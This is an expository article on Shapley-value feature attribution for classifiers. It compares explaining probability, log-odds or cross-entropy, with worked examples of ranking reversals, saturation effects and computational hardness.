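# Choosing the output to explain in classifier attribution: probability, log-odds or cross-entropy

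## What an attribution divides up, and where the choice of output enters

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine learning model by giving each feature of the input a number for its share in the result. A bank can use these numbers to tell a declined applicant how much income mattered compared with the length of their credit history, and a doctor can use them to find the part of a scan that most influenced a diagnosis. Many of these methods compute Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 in cooperative game theory as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members.

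A Shapley value attribution divides a single number among a model's features. A model that predicts house prices outputs one number, but a classifier outputs a probability for each class, so anyone who wants an attribution must first choose a number to explain. The usual candidates are the probability of one class, the log-odds of that class, and the cross-entropy loss. If that class is the correct one, any of these three numbers can be calculated from any other. However, they don't differ by a constant factor, as metres and feet do, so the choice between them can change how much is attributed to each feature by more than a change of units would.

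### From class scores to a single number

For each of its $K$ classes a typical classifier first computes a class score $z_k$, which can be any real number. (Machine-learning papers often call it a logit.) The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}},$$

which are all positive and add up to 1. Because the classes share a denominator, a rise in one class score lowers the probability of every other class. With only two classes the probabilities depend on nothing but the gap between the scores: $p_1 = \sigma(z_1 - z_2)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid function.

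The log-odds of a class with probability $p$ are

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

An even chance has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 0.982 has log-odds of 4, or odds of about 55 to 1. The logit function is the inverse of the sigmoid, so in a two-class model the log-odds equal $z_1 - z_2$, the number the network converts into a probability. With three or more classes, a class's score and its log-odds are different quantities, although both are called "logits".

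The cross-entropy loss is the negative log-probability of the label, $-\ln p(\text{label})$, where the label is the correct class according to the data. It is 0 when the model gives the label a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. Most classifiers learn by minimising it. Because the loss requires a label, we cannot compute it for a new loan applicant whose outcome is still unknown.

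Write $g$ for the output function, meaning whichever rule turns the classifier's output into the one number to explain.

### Removing features

To divide that number, we need to know what it would be if the model received only some of the features. A coalition $S$ is a set of features treated as present while the others are removed, and the value function $v$ assigns a number $v(S)$ to each coalition. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ coalitions, from the empty set $\emptyset$ to the full set $N$.

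Most models cannot run on an incomplete input, so a removed feature needs a stand-in value. The simplest source is a baseline, a single reference input $x'$ such as an average customer or a grey image. If $f$ is the classifier and $x$ the input to explain, then

$$v(S) = g\big(f(x_S,\, x'_{N \setminus S})\big),$$

where the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$ and the rest take theirs from $x'$. One can also draw the stand-ins from a background, a sample of many inputs, and average over it, in which case it matters whether $g$ comes before or after the average, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out. Or one can average only over inputs that agree with $x$ on the features in $S$, which gives a conditional expectation. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, catalogued further techniques, among them blurring parts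 of an image, filling the gaps with a generative model, and training a separate model for every coalition.

These techniques can give very different attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider the function $y^2$ on data with two features, $x$ and $y$. The input to explain has $x = 5$ and $y = 5$ and is rare in the data. Nearly all other inputs have $x = 1$ and $y$ equal to 1 or 2, so knowing that $x$ is 5 is enough to infer that $y$ is 5. The conditional expectation therefore gives $x$ half the credit, about 11.25 out of 22.5, even though the function does not depend on $x$, while a baseline gives it none.

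### The Shapley value

Suppose the features join the coalition one at a time, in random order. Each one changes $v$ by some amount when it arrives, and this change is its marginal contribution. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is its marginal contribution averaged over all orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. Calculating the sum exactly requires $v$ for every coalition, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample or uses the structure of the model. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) popularized the idea under the name SHAP.

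Four axioms single out this formula:

- Efficiency: the values of all the features add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: two features that contribute equally to every coalition receive equal values.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes $v$ receives 0.
- Linearity: if one adds two value functions, the Shapley values add as well, and if one multiplies $v$ by a constant, they grow by the same factor.

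A model from Robnik-Šikonja (2018), in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, illustrates the first three. It computes the parity of three binary features (whether an odd number of them equal 1) and ignores a fourth. It gives the correct class a probability of 1 when all three are known and 0.5 when any are missing. Removing any one of the three from the full input lowers the probability by 0.5, so the three drops sum to 1.5, even though removing all three together lowers it by only 0.5. In the Shapley calculation, a feature changes the probability only when it is added after the other two, which happens in a third of the orders, so each receives about 0.167 and the sum is 0.5. The fourth feature receives 0 under both methods.

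Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the axioms determine a unique attribution only once $v$ is fixed, and that researchers have fixed it in many ways. They are objecting to the claim, often made, that the axioms prove Shapley values are the uniquely correct attribution. Their objection concerns removal, but it applies equally to $g$, which none of the four axioms constrains.

Because Shapley values are linear, replacing $v$ with $a v + b$, for constants $a$ and $b$, is harmless. It multiplies every Shapley value by $a$, and $b$ cancels because each marginal contribution is a difference. Switching from natural logarithms to base 2 is a change of this kind, as is switching from log-probability to cross-entropy, which only flips the signs. Covert and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the loss so that helpful features get positive values. Converting log-odds to probability is not a change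 of this kind, because the curve relating them is S-shaped.

### Credit that belongs to a group

Some effects have no single owner. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, take the sentence "he is a green hand", in which "green" and "hand" mean a beginner only when they stand together. The Harsanyi dividend isolates what a set of features adds to $v$ beyond everything that its smaller subsets already add:

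$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

For a pair this comes to $v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\emptyset)$. The dividends of all the coalitions add up to $v(N)$, so they are a complete inventory of the prediction. They also give another way to read the Shapley value, which splits each dividend equally among the features in the set:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{I(S)}{|S|}.$$

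The dividend of a pair describes what happens when nothing else is present. The Shapley interaction index instead asks how much the arrival of $j$ changes the contribution of $i$, averaged over the company in which the two might find themselves:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big(v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)\big).$$

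In a model with only two features, $T$ can only be empty, so the index equals the dividend. With more features the two differ, and the index lacks the efficiency property. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, argue that it can therefore exaggerate interactions or give them an apparently wrong sign, and they propose an alternative whose terms add up to the total.

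### A two-feature example

Suppose a binary classifier for spam has two features, $A$ and $B$. Its log-odds for spam are $-1$ with both features removed, 1 with $A$ alone, 2 with $B$ alone, and 4 with both. The message is spam, so the log-probability of spam equals the negative of the cross-entropy loss. The table shows $v$ on each scale, with the Shapley values below it.

| | Log-odds | Probability | Log-probability |
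|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | −1 | 0.269 | −1.313 |
| $A$ only | 1 | 0.731 | −0.313 |
| $B$ only | 2 | 0.881 | −0.127 |
| Both | 4 | 0.982 | −0.018 |
| Shapley value of $A$ | 2 | 0.282 | 0.554 |
| Shapley value of $B$ | 3 | 0.431 | 0.741 |
| Total to divide | 5 | 0.713 | 1.295 |

With two features there are only two orders to average. In log-odds, $A$ adds 2 if it comes first ($-1$ to 1) and 2 if it comes after $B$ (2 to 4), so its value is 2, and in the same way $B$ adds 3 both times. In probability, $A$ adds 0.462 if it comes first but only 0.101 after $B$, and the average is 0.282. For $B$ the two contributions are 0.612 and 0.251, which average 0.431. In log-probability $A$ adds 1.000 or 0.109, and $B$ adds 1.186 or 0.295. (The averages come from unrounded figures.)

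$A$ gets a similar share of the total on all three scales, with 40 percent of the log-odds, 39.5 percent of the probability and 42.8 percent of the log-probability. Averaging over the two orders hides most of the difference between the scales. $A$ adds 2 units of log-odds in either order, but the amount it adds to the probability falls by more than three quarters when $B$ is already present. The two features therefore have no interaction in log-odds and a negative interaction in probability and log-probability.

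The example also understates how much the choice of output can affect rankings. With two features, $\phi_B - \phi_A$ always equals $v(\{B\}) - v(\{A\})$, so no output function that rises with the log-odds can put $A$ ahead of $B$. With a third feature $C$, the gap between $B$ and $A$ becomes the average of two differences, $v(\{B\}) - v(\{A\})$ and $v(\{B,C\}) - v(\{A,C\})$. If those have opposite signs, the choice of $g$ can determine which feature ranks higher.

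### Three choices behind one column of numbers

Computing an attribution for a classifier involves choosing how to remove features, which output function to apply, and which index to use to divide the result. The columns in the example differ only in the output function. They use the same baseline and Shapley formula.

Covert and colleagues sorted 26 explanation methods along these lines and showed that the parts can be freely recombined. Replacing the model's prediction with its loss on the label, while keeping the Shapley value and the conditional expectation, turns SHAP into LossSHAP. One can also keep the prediction and replace the Shapley value with a simpler summary, such as the change in the prediction when a single feature is removed from the full input. The outputs they list include the prediction (optionally as log-odds), the loss for one example, and the average loss over a dataset.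 They also noted that researchers had paid more attention to how to remove features than to which quantity to explain, citing nine earlier papers that explicitly considered the first question and two that considered the second.

Notation is part of the trouble, because the symbol $v(S)$ combines the removal technique and the output function, and a discussion of "the choice of value function" can easily cover only removal. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that urges researchers to report their assumptions, call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice". They then describe three versions of it, which differ only in how they treat absent features. They choose the output function earlier, in the sentence that sets $f$ to the class score when there are several classes. Two teams that explain different outputs of the same classifier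 could both report "Shapley values with a mean baseline", even though they divided up different totals.

### Different outputs since 2008

The choice of output already arose in 2008, before SHAP, when Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko described a method, later called EXPLAIN, that removes one feature at a time and compares the predictions before and after. They offered three ways to compare them: the difference in class probabilities, the difference in information (the change in the base-2 logarithm of the probability), and the weight of evidence (the change in log-odds). Robnik-Šikonja restates the three options in his 2018 overview, where he calls the second "information gain".

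Their measures disagree about how much more $B$ matters than $A$ in the spam filter. Removing $A$ from the full message lowers the probability by 0.101, the information measure by 0.157 bits, and the weight of evidence by 2.89 bits. Removing $B$ lowers them by 0.251, 0.426 bits and 4.33 bits. So $B$ matters 1.5 times as much as $A$ by weight of evidence, but about 2.5 times as much by probability and 2.7 times by information. The disagreement is clearer here than in the Shapley values, where averaging over orders partly hid it.

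Later methods used different outputs from among these. IME, the successor that considers all subsets of features instead of one feature at a time, computes Shapley values of the expected class probability. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, kept the weight of evidence when they adapted the 2008 method to image networks. By 2023 there was no standard choice. In an appendix, Li and Zhang list three in use: the cross-entropy loss, which they credit to a 2020 paper by Covert and co-authors; the probability of the true class, which they credit to Lundberg and Lee; and the log-odds of the true class, which they adopt themselves, following an earlier paper.

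Papers from 2026 still don't agree on which output to explain. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) divides the class score of a masked image, *Shapley in Context* (2026) divides class probabilities for financial text, one class at a time, and *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) works with log-odds. Direct comparisons are rarer. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) estimated Shapley values for the same models on both the probability and log-odds scales, and found that the two did about equally well on some tasks and log-odds did clearly better on others.

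## Probability: what it measures and how saturation changes Shapley values

Explaining a probability means dividing its change among the features. In the spam filter, the two features share a rise of 71 percentage points. Most readers already understand percentage points, so papers that compute attributions in log-odds sometimes restate them as probabilities. *Development and validation of a prediction model for infection*, a study of chronic wounds, computed SHAP values in log-odds and, for a probability view, "converted the contributions to the probability scale". Such a conversion is harder than it sounds, because a Shapley value depends on every coalition from the empty one to the full one, and a change of scale affects each coalition differently.

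### Only affine rescaling preserves the shares

Apart from the affine changes already described, $av + b$, no transformation is safe in every case, and two features are enough to prove it. Their Shapley values differ by $v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\})$ and add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, so the gap between them as a fraction of the total is

$$\frac{v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\})}{v(N) - v(\emptyset)}.$$

Suppose a function $h$ converts log-odds to another scale and preserves this fraction whatever the four numbers are. If $v(N)$ and $v(\emptyset)$ stay fixed while the other two vary, $h(v(\{A\})) - h(v(\{B\}))$ must be a constant multiple of $v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\})$ for every pair of values. This is true only if $h$ is a straight line, $h(t) = at + b$.

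A short stretch of the sigmoid is nearly straight, so if all the coalitions give similar probabilities, the attributions in probability and log-odds are nearly proportional. The choice between the two scales then hardly matters, but it does matter when the coalitions are spread out along the curve.

### The slope of probability against log-odds

If $t$ is the log-odds of a class and $p = \sigma(t)$ its probability, then differentiating the sigmoid gives

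$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{e^{-t}}{(1+e^{-t})^2} = p(1-p).$$

This slope is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, 0.09 at $p = 0.9$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. The table shows how much one extra unit of log-odds changes the probability from four starting points.

| Log-odds | Probability before | Probability after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.231 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.881 | 0.953 | 0.072 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0.011 |
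| 6 to 7 | 0.9975 | 0.9991 | 0.0016 |

The curve is symmetric, so the same flattening happens near 0.

Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, illustrate the effect with two people whom a logistic regression scores for risk. Alice's risk is 0.1 and Bob's is 0.25. Both learn that one feature has a coefficient of 1.61, so an extra unit of it multiplies the odds by 5. That unit raises Alice's risk to 0.357 and Bob's to 0.625, so only Bob crosses the 0.5 threshold into the high-risk group, although both received the same explanation.

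For a change this large, the slope at the starting point is a poor guide, and we need its average over the distance covered. Let $\Delta_i(S)$ be the amount by which feature $i$ changes the log-odds when it joins coalition $S$, and let $m_i(S)$ be the average of $p(1-p)$ over that stretch. With a single baseline, the Shapley value in probability is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\; m_i(S)\,\Delta_i(S).$$

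The Shapley value in log-odds is the same sum without $m_i(S)$. So the Shapley value in probability gives the most weight to coalitions that leave the outcome uncertain, and very little to coalitions that already make it nearly certain. In the spam filter, $A$ adds 2 units of log-odds in either order, but the average slope is 0.231 when $A$ comes first and 0.051 when it comes after $B$.

### When two features can change places

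Subtract the Shapley value of $j$ from that of $i$. The terms in $v(S)$ and in $v(S \cup \{i,j\})$ cancel, which leaves

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\big).$$

These are the weights of the Shapley interaction index, and they add up to 1. The gap between two features' Shapley values is therefore a weighted average of the change in output when $i$ replaces $j$ and the rest of the coalition stays the same.

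If replacing $j$ with $i$ always raises $v$, it also always raises any increasing function of $v$, so $i$ has the larger Shapley value on every such scale. This happens in a logistic regression with a single baseline, because the features add up in log-odds. If feature $k$ contributes $a_k$, replacing $j$ with $i$ always changes the log-odds by $a_i - a_j$. The Shapley values also have the same signs in probability as in log-odds, since a feature with a positive $a_k$ raises the log-odds, and hence the probability, of every coalition it joins.

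However, charts commonly rank features by absolute size, and that order can change even here. Suppose the baseline has log-odds of 2, and features $A$, $B$ and $C$ contribute 3, −2 and 3. In probability $A$ and $C$ receive 0.129 each and $B$ receives −0.141, so the smallest contribution has become the largest. The baseline probability is 0.881, which leaves far more room to fall than to rise. (It takes at least three features to do this. With two, the values add up to the total change in the output, which has the same sign on both scales.)

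The signed order can also change once features interact in log-odds. Here is an example with three features and a single baseline:

| | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0.269 |
| $A$ | 0 | 0.500 |
| $B$ | 1 | 0.731 |
| $C$ | 2 | 0.881 |
| $A$ and $B$ | 2 | 0.881 |
| $A$ and $C$ | 6 | 0.998 |
| $B$ and $C$ | 4 | 0.982 |
| All three | 7 | 0.999 |
| Shapley value of $A$ | 2.17 | 0.127 |
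| Shapley value of $B$ | 1.67 | 0.235 |
| Shapley value of $C$ | 4.17 | 0.368 |

The difference between the Shapley values of $A$ and $B$ is the average effect of replacing $B$ with $A$, without $C$ and with it. In log-odds, the replacement loses 1 unit when $C$ is absent and gains 2 when $C$ is present, so $A$'s value is 0.5 higher than $B$'s. In probability, the loss is 0.231 and the gain only 0.016, so $A$'s value is 0.108 lower. Most of what $A$ adds in log-odds depends on $C$, but $C$ alone already brings the probability to 0.881. The 4 units that $A$ adds to $C$ therefore raise the probability by only 0.117, about half as much as the single unit it adds to the empty coalition.

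The example also shows why log-odds attributions can't be converted to probability attributions afterwards. A second model, whose features add up in log-odds, has a baseline of −1 and contributions of 2.17, 1.67 and 4.17. Its log-odds attributions and its outputs for the baseline and the full input match those of the model in the table. Yet in probability it gives $A$ 0.220 and $B$ 0.168, so $A$ stays ahead. Any formula that uses only these shared values gives both models the same answer, so it is wrong for at least one of them. Multiplying the log-odds attributions by a common factor, so that they add up to the change in probability, leaves their proportions unchanged. One has to compute Shapley values for the probability from the coalitions' probabilities.

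A feature's Shapley value can also have different signs in log-odds and in probability. *Improving sport horse selection using machine learning* computes SHAP values in log-odds for a tree-based model that predicts which young horses will become elite show jumpers. It argues that because probability always rises with log-odds, a positive value still means that the feature raises the predicted probability. That holds for each marginal contribution, but not always for their average, which is the Shapley value. Suppose a model has log-odds of 0 with neither of two features, −1 with $A$ alone, 4 with $B$ alone and 7 with both. In log-odds, $A$ contributes −1 without $B$ and 3 with it, an average of +1. In probability, the contributions are −0.231 and 0.017, an average of −0.107. Tree-based models can contain interactions like this, so the paper's reading is a reasonable rule of thumb but can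 fail for particular features.

### Reversals that come from the background

Even a model with no interactions in log-odds can produce a reversal if the stand-in values come from many background rows. The best-known example is in *How a squashing function can effect feature importance*, a page in the SHAP software's documentation. It uses a made-up model whose log-odds (the "margin") rise by 1 if feature $A$ is above 0 and by 100 if feature $B$ is above 1.5. (The text gives the threshold for $B$ as 2, but the code uses 1.5.) The background has 500 rows of random numbers. In the input to explain, both features are 0, so neither effect applies and the probability is 0.5.

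In log-odds, $A$ has a Shapley value of −0.506 and $B$ has −6.0, so $B$ is about 12 times as important as $A$. In probability, $A$ has −0.113 and $B$ has −0.027, so $A$ is about 4 times as important as $B$. The values are negative because this input lacks increases that some background rows have.

The published values determine how many background rows are of each kind. If each output is transformed before averaging, an attribution against a background is the average of the attributions against its rows, so the table below breaks the result down completely.

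| Background rows | Number | $A$, log-odds | $B$, log-odds | $A$, probability | $B$, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only $A$ above its threshold | 238 | −1 | 0 | −0.231 | 0 |
| Only $B$ above its threshold | 15 | 0 | −100 | 0 | −0.500 |
| Both above | 15 | −1 | −100 | −0.116 | −0.384 |
| Neither above | 232 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 500 | −0.506 | −6.0 | −0.113 | −0.027 |

The choice between log-odds and probability changes how much each row counts, but it doesn't reverse the order of the two features in any single row. A row where only $B$ is high counts 100 times as much as one where only $A$ is high in log-odds, but only about twice as much in probability, because the probability can fall at most from 1 to 0.5. The 30 rows with a high $B$ therefore dominate the average in log-odds, while the 253 rows with a high $A$ outweigh them in probability.

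Log-odds and probability can also disagree when effects are far smaller than 100 units. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, simulated a million inputs to a logistic regression with two independent, normally distributed features. When the features' contributions to the log-odds had standard deviations of 2 and 1 and the average log-odds was 0, the two scales disagreed about the sign of a Shapley value in 6.45 percent of cases and about which feature was more important in 3.53 percent. With an average of 1, the rates rose to 10.71 and 5.53 percent. With standard deviations a hundred times smaller, disagreements nearly vanished, as expected on a short stretch of the curve. With standard deviations a hundred times larger, they reached about 21 percent for signs and 7 percent for the more important feature.

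The sign disagreements arise because learning a feature's value reduces uncertainty about the total log-odds, which can change the expected probability even if the expected log-odds stay the same. Suppose the average log-odds are positive and a feature is exactly at its average. Learning its value doesn't change the expected log-odds, so its Shapley value in log-odds is 0. But when most cases lie on the upper half of the curve, a drop in log-odds lowers the probability more than an equal rise increases it, so less uncertainty means a higher expected probability. The feature therefore gets a positive Shapley value in probability. If the feature is slightly below average, this gain can outweigh the effect of the lower log-odds, making its Shapley value negative in log-odds but positive in probability.

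Kumar and Chandran found a similar effect on overall importance, which they measured by summing absolute Shapley values over all inputs. With standard deviations of 5 and 1, the stronger feature was 5 times as important as the weaker one in log-odds but 6.4 times in probability.

### Expected costs and default rates

The best argument for probability, I'd put as follows in terms of a lender's books: money is proportional to it.

 

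Suppose a repaid loan earns a lender 1,000 dollars and a default costs it 10,000. If the probability of default is $p$, the expected profit is $1000(1-p) - 10000p = 1000 - 11000p$, which is an affine function of $p$. By linearity, a feature that adds 0.05 to the probability of default lowers the expected profit by 550 dollars. Log-odds have no such conversion, because the cost of an extra unit depends on the applicant's starting log-odds.

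Probabilities also add up across cases. The expected number of defaults in a portfolio is the sum of the loans' default probabilities, so summing each feature's attributions over the loans explains the portfolio's total. Kumar and Chandran give the expected default rate as an example of when probability is the right output to explain. All of this assumes the probabilities are accurate. If loans with a predicted risk of 10 percent default 20 percent of the time, the attributions explain a total that is too low.

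Probability is also bounded, which helps. Every marginal contribution is a difference between two numbers from 0 to 1, so every Shapley value lies between −1 and 1, and a few extreme background rows can't outweigh the rest as they do for $B$ in the SHAP example.

### Which scale people can read

Clinical authors often take it for granted that probabilities are easy to interpret. *Radiomics-based explainable artificial intelligence to predict treatment response*, a study of lung radiotherapy, calls log-odds "difficult to interpret" and uses a software option to rescale its SHAP values to probabilities.

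Dervovic and colleagues tested something close to this claim. They showed AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, JPMorgan, the coefficients of small two-feature models and asked how the output would change if one input changed. Half the models were logistic regressions. The others were approximations that replace the sigmoid with a straight line clipped at 0 and 1, so that each coefficient is a change in probability. The analysis covered 36 participants. Their success rate with the straight-line models was 23 to 50 percentage points higher for the size of the change (a 95 percent confidence interval), but only 3 to 16 points higher for its direction. Most participants still said that neither kind of model was easier to use.

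The study shows that even specialists struggle to convert log-odds to probabilities in their heads. It is weaker evidence for reporting Shapley values in probability, because the participants worked with coefficients. Readers can use a coefficient in a linear model to predict how the output changes when an input changes, at least until the output reaches 0 or 1. They can't use a Shapley value in probability that way, because it is an average over coalitions for one input.

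Other user studies provide less evidence about the choice of scale. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts think explanations must provide under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, presented a credit decision on a scale from 0 to 1. The features lowered the score for "good credit" from an average of 0.7 to 0.32. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals strongly supported SHAP charts, but several at first found the axis labels and units unclear. A brief explanation resolved the confusion, which suggests that a clear label may matter as much as the unit.

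In the US, a lender that turns down an applicant must state the principal reasons, but the official interpretation of the rule doesn't require any particular method for selecting them, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out. The ranking still matters because the lender may not omit a principal reason, and a reversal like the one between $A$ and $B$ could change which factor it reports. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* uses log-odds for these denial notices and compares a declined applicant with real applicants whose estimated risk was at or just below the cutoff.

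The decision gives no reason to prefer either scale, since any cutoff in probability corresponds to a cutoff in log-odds. Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining the yes-or-no decision directly when that is what the model is for. They also describe a drawback of this approach, which is that the attributions jump at the cutoff, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of it can receive very different explanations.

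### What saturation hides

The main objection to probability is that it makes strong evidence look negligible once the model is confident. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, gave five image networks a photograph of two zebras and then removed parts of it. Removing the zebra's head left the probability of "zebra" at 0.9999 in AlexNet and lowered it from 0.9805 to 0.9711 in DenseNet. A method that measures importance by such drops would assign the head almost none. In log-odds, however, DenseNet's drop is 0.40, about the same as a drop in probability from 60 to 50 percent.

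Part of the problem comes from removing one feature at a time. Gu and Tresp illustrate this with a classifier whose probability is the maximum of three binary features. If the first two are 1 and the third is 0, removing any one feature leaves the probability at 1, so all three score 0. Shapley values avoid this. With a baseline of zeros, the first two features get 0.5 each, because each raises the probability from 0 to 1 when it is added before the other, which happens in half of the possible orders.

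Another part of the problem comes from the model, so changing the output function won't remove it. Two zebras provide more stripes than a network needs, so it may compute nearly the same class score without some of them. When Gu and Tresp repeated the experiment with class scores instead of probabilities, the flatness persisted in some networks, including Inception-V3 and ResNet. A tiny change in probability can therefore mean either that the curve flattened a large change in log-odds or that the evidence was redundant.

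Where the flattening of the probability curve changes the Shapley values, defenders of probability can argue that probability is still measuring the right thing. Going from 98 to 99.99 percent takes 5.3 units of log-odds, while going from 50 to 60 percent takes 0.4. As the SHAP documentation explains, choosing probability means treating the first change as less important than the second, even though it requires far more evidence. This is correct for expected costs: if an error costs a million dollars, the first change reduces the expected cost by 19,900 dollars and the second by 100,000. But the flattening removes information needed by someone who wants to know which evidence made the model so confident.

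### The cost of exact computation

Probability is also harder to work with computationally. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that when features are independent, computing a model's Shapley values is as hard as computing its average output, up to a polynomial amount of extra work. The average output can be computed from the Shapley values because, by efficiency, subtracting them all from the prediction leaves the average. Conversely, a coalition's weight depends only on its size, so the Shapley values can be computed from the sums of $v$ over all coalitions of each size. These sums are the coefficients of a polynomial, and the researchers solved for them by computing the average output under several altered feature distributions.

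They then showed that the average probability from a logistic regression is #P-hard to compute, even if every feature is an independent coin flip. That makes it at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known efficient algorithm. Their proof uses the problem of counting the ways to split a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Intuitively, the two problems are connected because a steep sigmoid is almost a step from 0 to 1, so averaging it over all inputs nearly amounts to counting the subsets whose sum exceeds a threshold.

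The same model has a closed-form solution in log-odds, where a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Van den Broeck and colleagues list naive Bayes classifiers among the hard cases, but *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) uses an exact formula based on their log-odds contributions.

Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found a similar pattern in *Additive Models Explained*, which studies models that add up a separate function of each feature. If each feature has a small, fixed set of possible values, computing Shapley values for the sum takes polynomial time, but computing them for a yes-or-no decision based on the sum is #P-complete. This is a parallel result and not a generalization, because they analysed the decision and not the probability. Limiting the precision of the model's weights can make the decision case manageable.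 *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) shows that the difficulty doesn't depend on conditional expectations, since it also affects Shapley values with a single baseline, for neural networks with sigmoid activations and for classifiers made of many decision trees.

These results concern exact answers in the worst case, so they don't rule out exact calculation for small models or estimation for larger ones. With 15 features, there are only 32,768 coalitions to evaluate. For larger models, one can sample random orders. Because every marginal contribution to a probability lies between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that about 74,000 sampled orders will estimate a feature's Shapley value to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, however many features there are. Log-odds have no fixed range, so this guarantee doesn't extend to them in general. But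 even for probability, an error of 0.01 is too large to rank features whose contributions saturation has reduced to 0.001.

The computational advantage of log-odds also depends on how one removes features. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that with conditional expectations and dependent features, computing exact Shapley values can be hard even for a function that returns the value of one feature. Switching from probability to log-odds does not make exact computation easy in that setting.

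## Log-odds: attributions as weight of evidence

The main argument for explaining log-odds is that independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. A doctor who finds two unrelated signs of a disease can add the log-odds each one contributes, in either order. She can't do this with probabilities, because how much a sign raises the probability depends on how high the probability already was.

### Bayes' rule as a sum

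Let $Y=1$ mean that a case belongs to the class of interest and $Y=0$ that it doesn't, and let $x$ be what we know about the case. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(Y=1\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid Y=1)\,P(Y=1)}{P(x)},$$

and the same formula holds for $Y=0$. If we divide one by the other, $P(x)$ cancels, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1\mid x)}{P(Y=0\mid x)} = \ln\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)} + \ln\frac{P(x\mid Y=1)}{P(x\mid Y=0)}.$$

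The left side is the posterior log-odds, after seeing $x$. The right side is the prior log-odds plus the log likelihood ratio, which compares how common $x$ is in the two classes. The statistician I. J. Good popularized the log likelihood ratio under the name "weight of evidence", beginning with his 1950 book *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea back to an 1878 article by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. In the paper's example, a fever is twice as common among patients with flu as among patients without it. A fever therefore doubles the odds of flu, whatever they were before, and its weight of evidence is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

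If $x$ consists of several features that are independent within each class, the likelihoods multiply, so the weights of evidence add:

$$\ln\frac{P(x\mid Y=1)}{P(x\mid Y=0)} = \sum_i \ln\frac{P(x_i\mid Y=1)}{P(x_i\mid Y=0)}.$$

Suppose 1 percent of people have a disease, and a positive result on any of three independent tests is 20 times as common among them as among everyone else. Each positive result adds $\ln 20$, or 3.00, to the log-odds. The probability rises from 1 percent to 16.8, then 80.2, then 98.8. In probability the second result adds four times as much as the first, although the two are equally good evidence. (As in the spam filter, averaging over orders hides this: the three tests have equal Shapley values on either scale.)

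*Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) used the sum to explain a breast cancer classifier. For one tissue sample, the prior log-odds and the cells' radius and area all counted slightly against cancer, but the cells' concavity and compactness counted so strongly for it that the model predicted a malignant tumour. A reader can check such an explanation by adding the features' positive and negative contributions to the prior log-odds.

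### Keeping the base rate apart

The prior is the starting value, $v(\emptyset)$, and a Shapley attribution does not assign it to any feature. This is also true in probability, but there the prior still affects the size of every feature's attribution.

Suppose the spam filter's training data was half spam, but only 1 percent of a user's real mail is spam. If spam looks the same in both places, and so does ordinary mail, the correction under Bayes' rule is to subtract 4.6 from the log-odds of every coalition. The constant cancels out of each marginal contribution, so $A$ and $B$ still receive 2 and 3. In probability, their Shapley values fall from 0.28 and 0.43 to 0.15 and 0.20, even though neither feature has changed.

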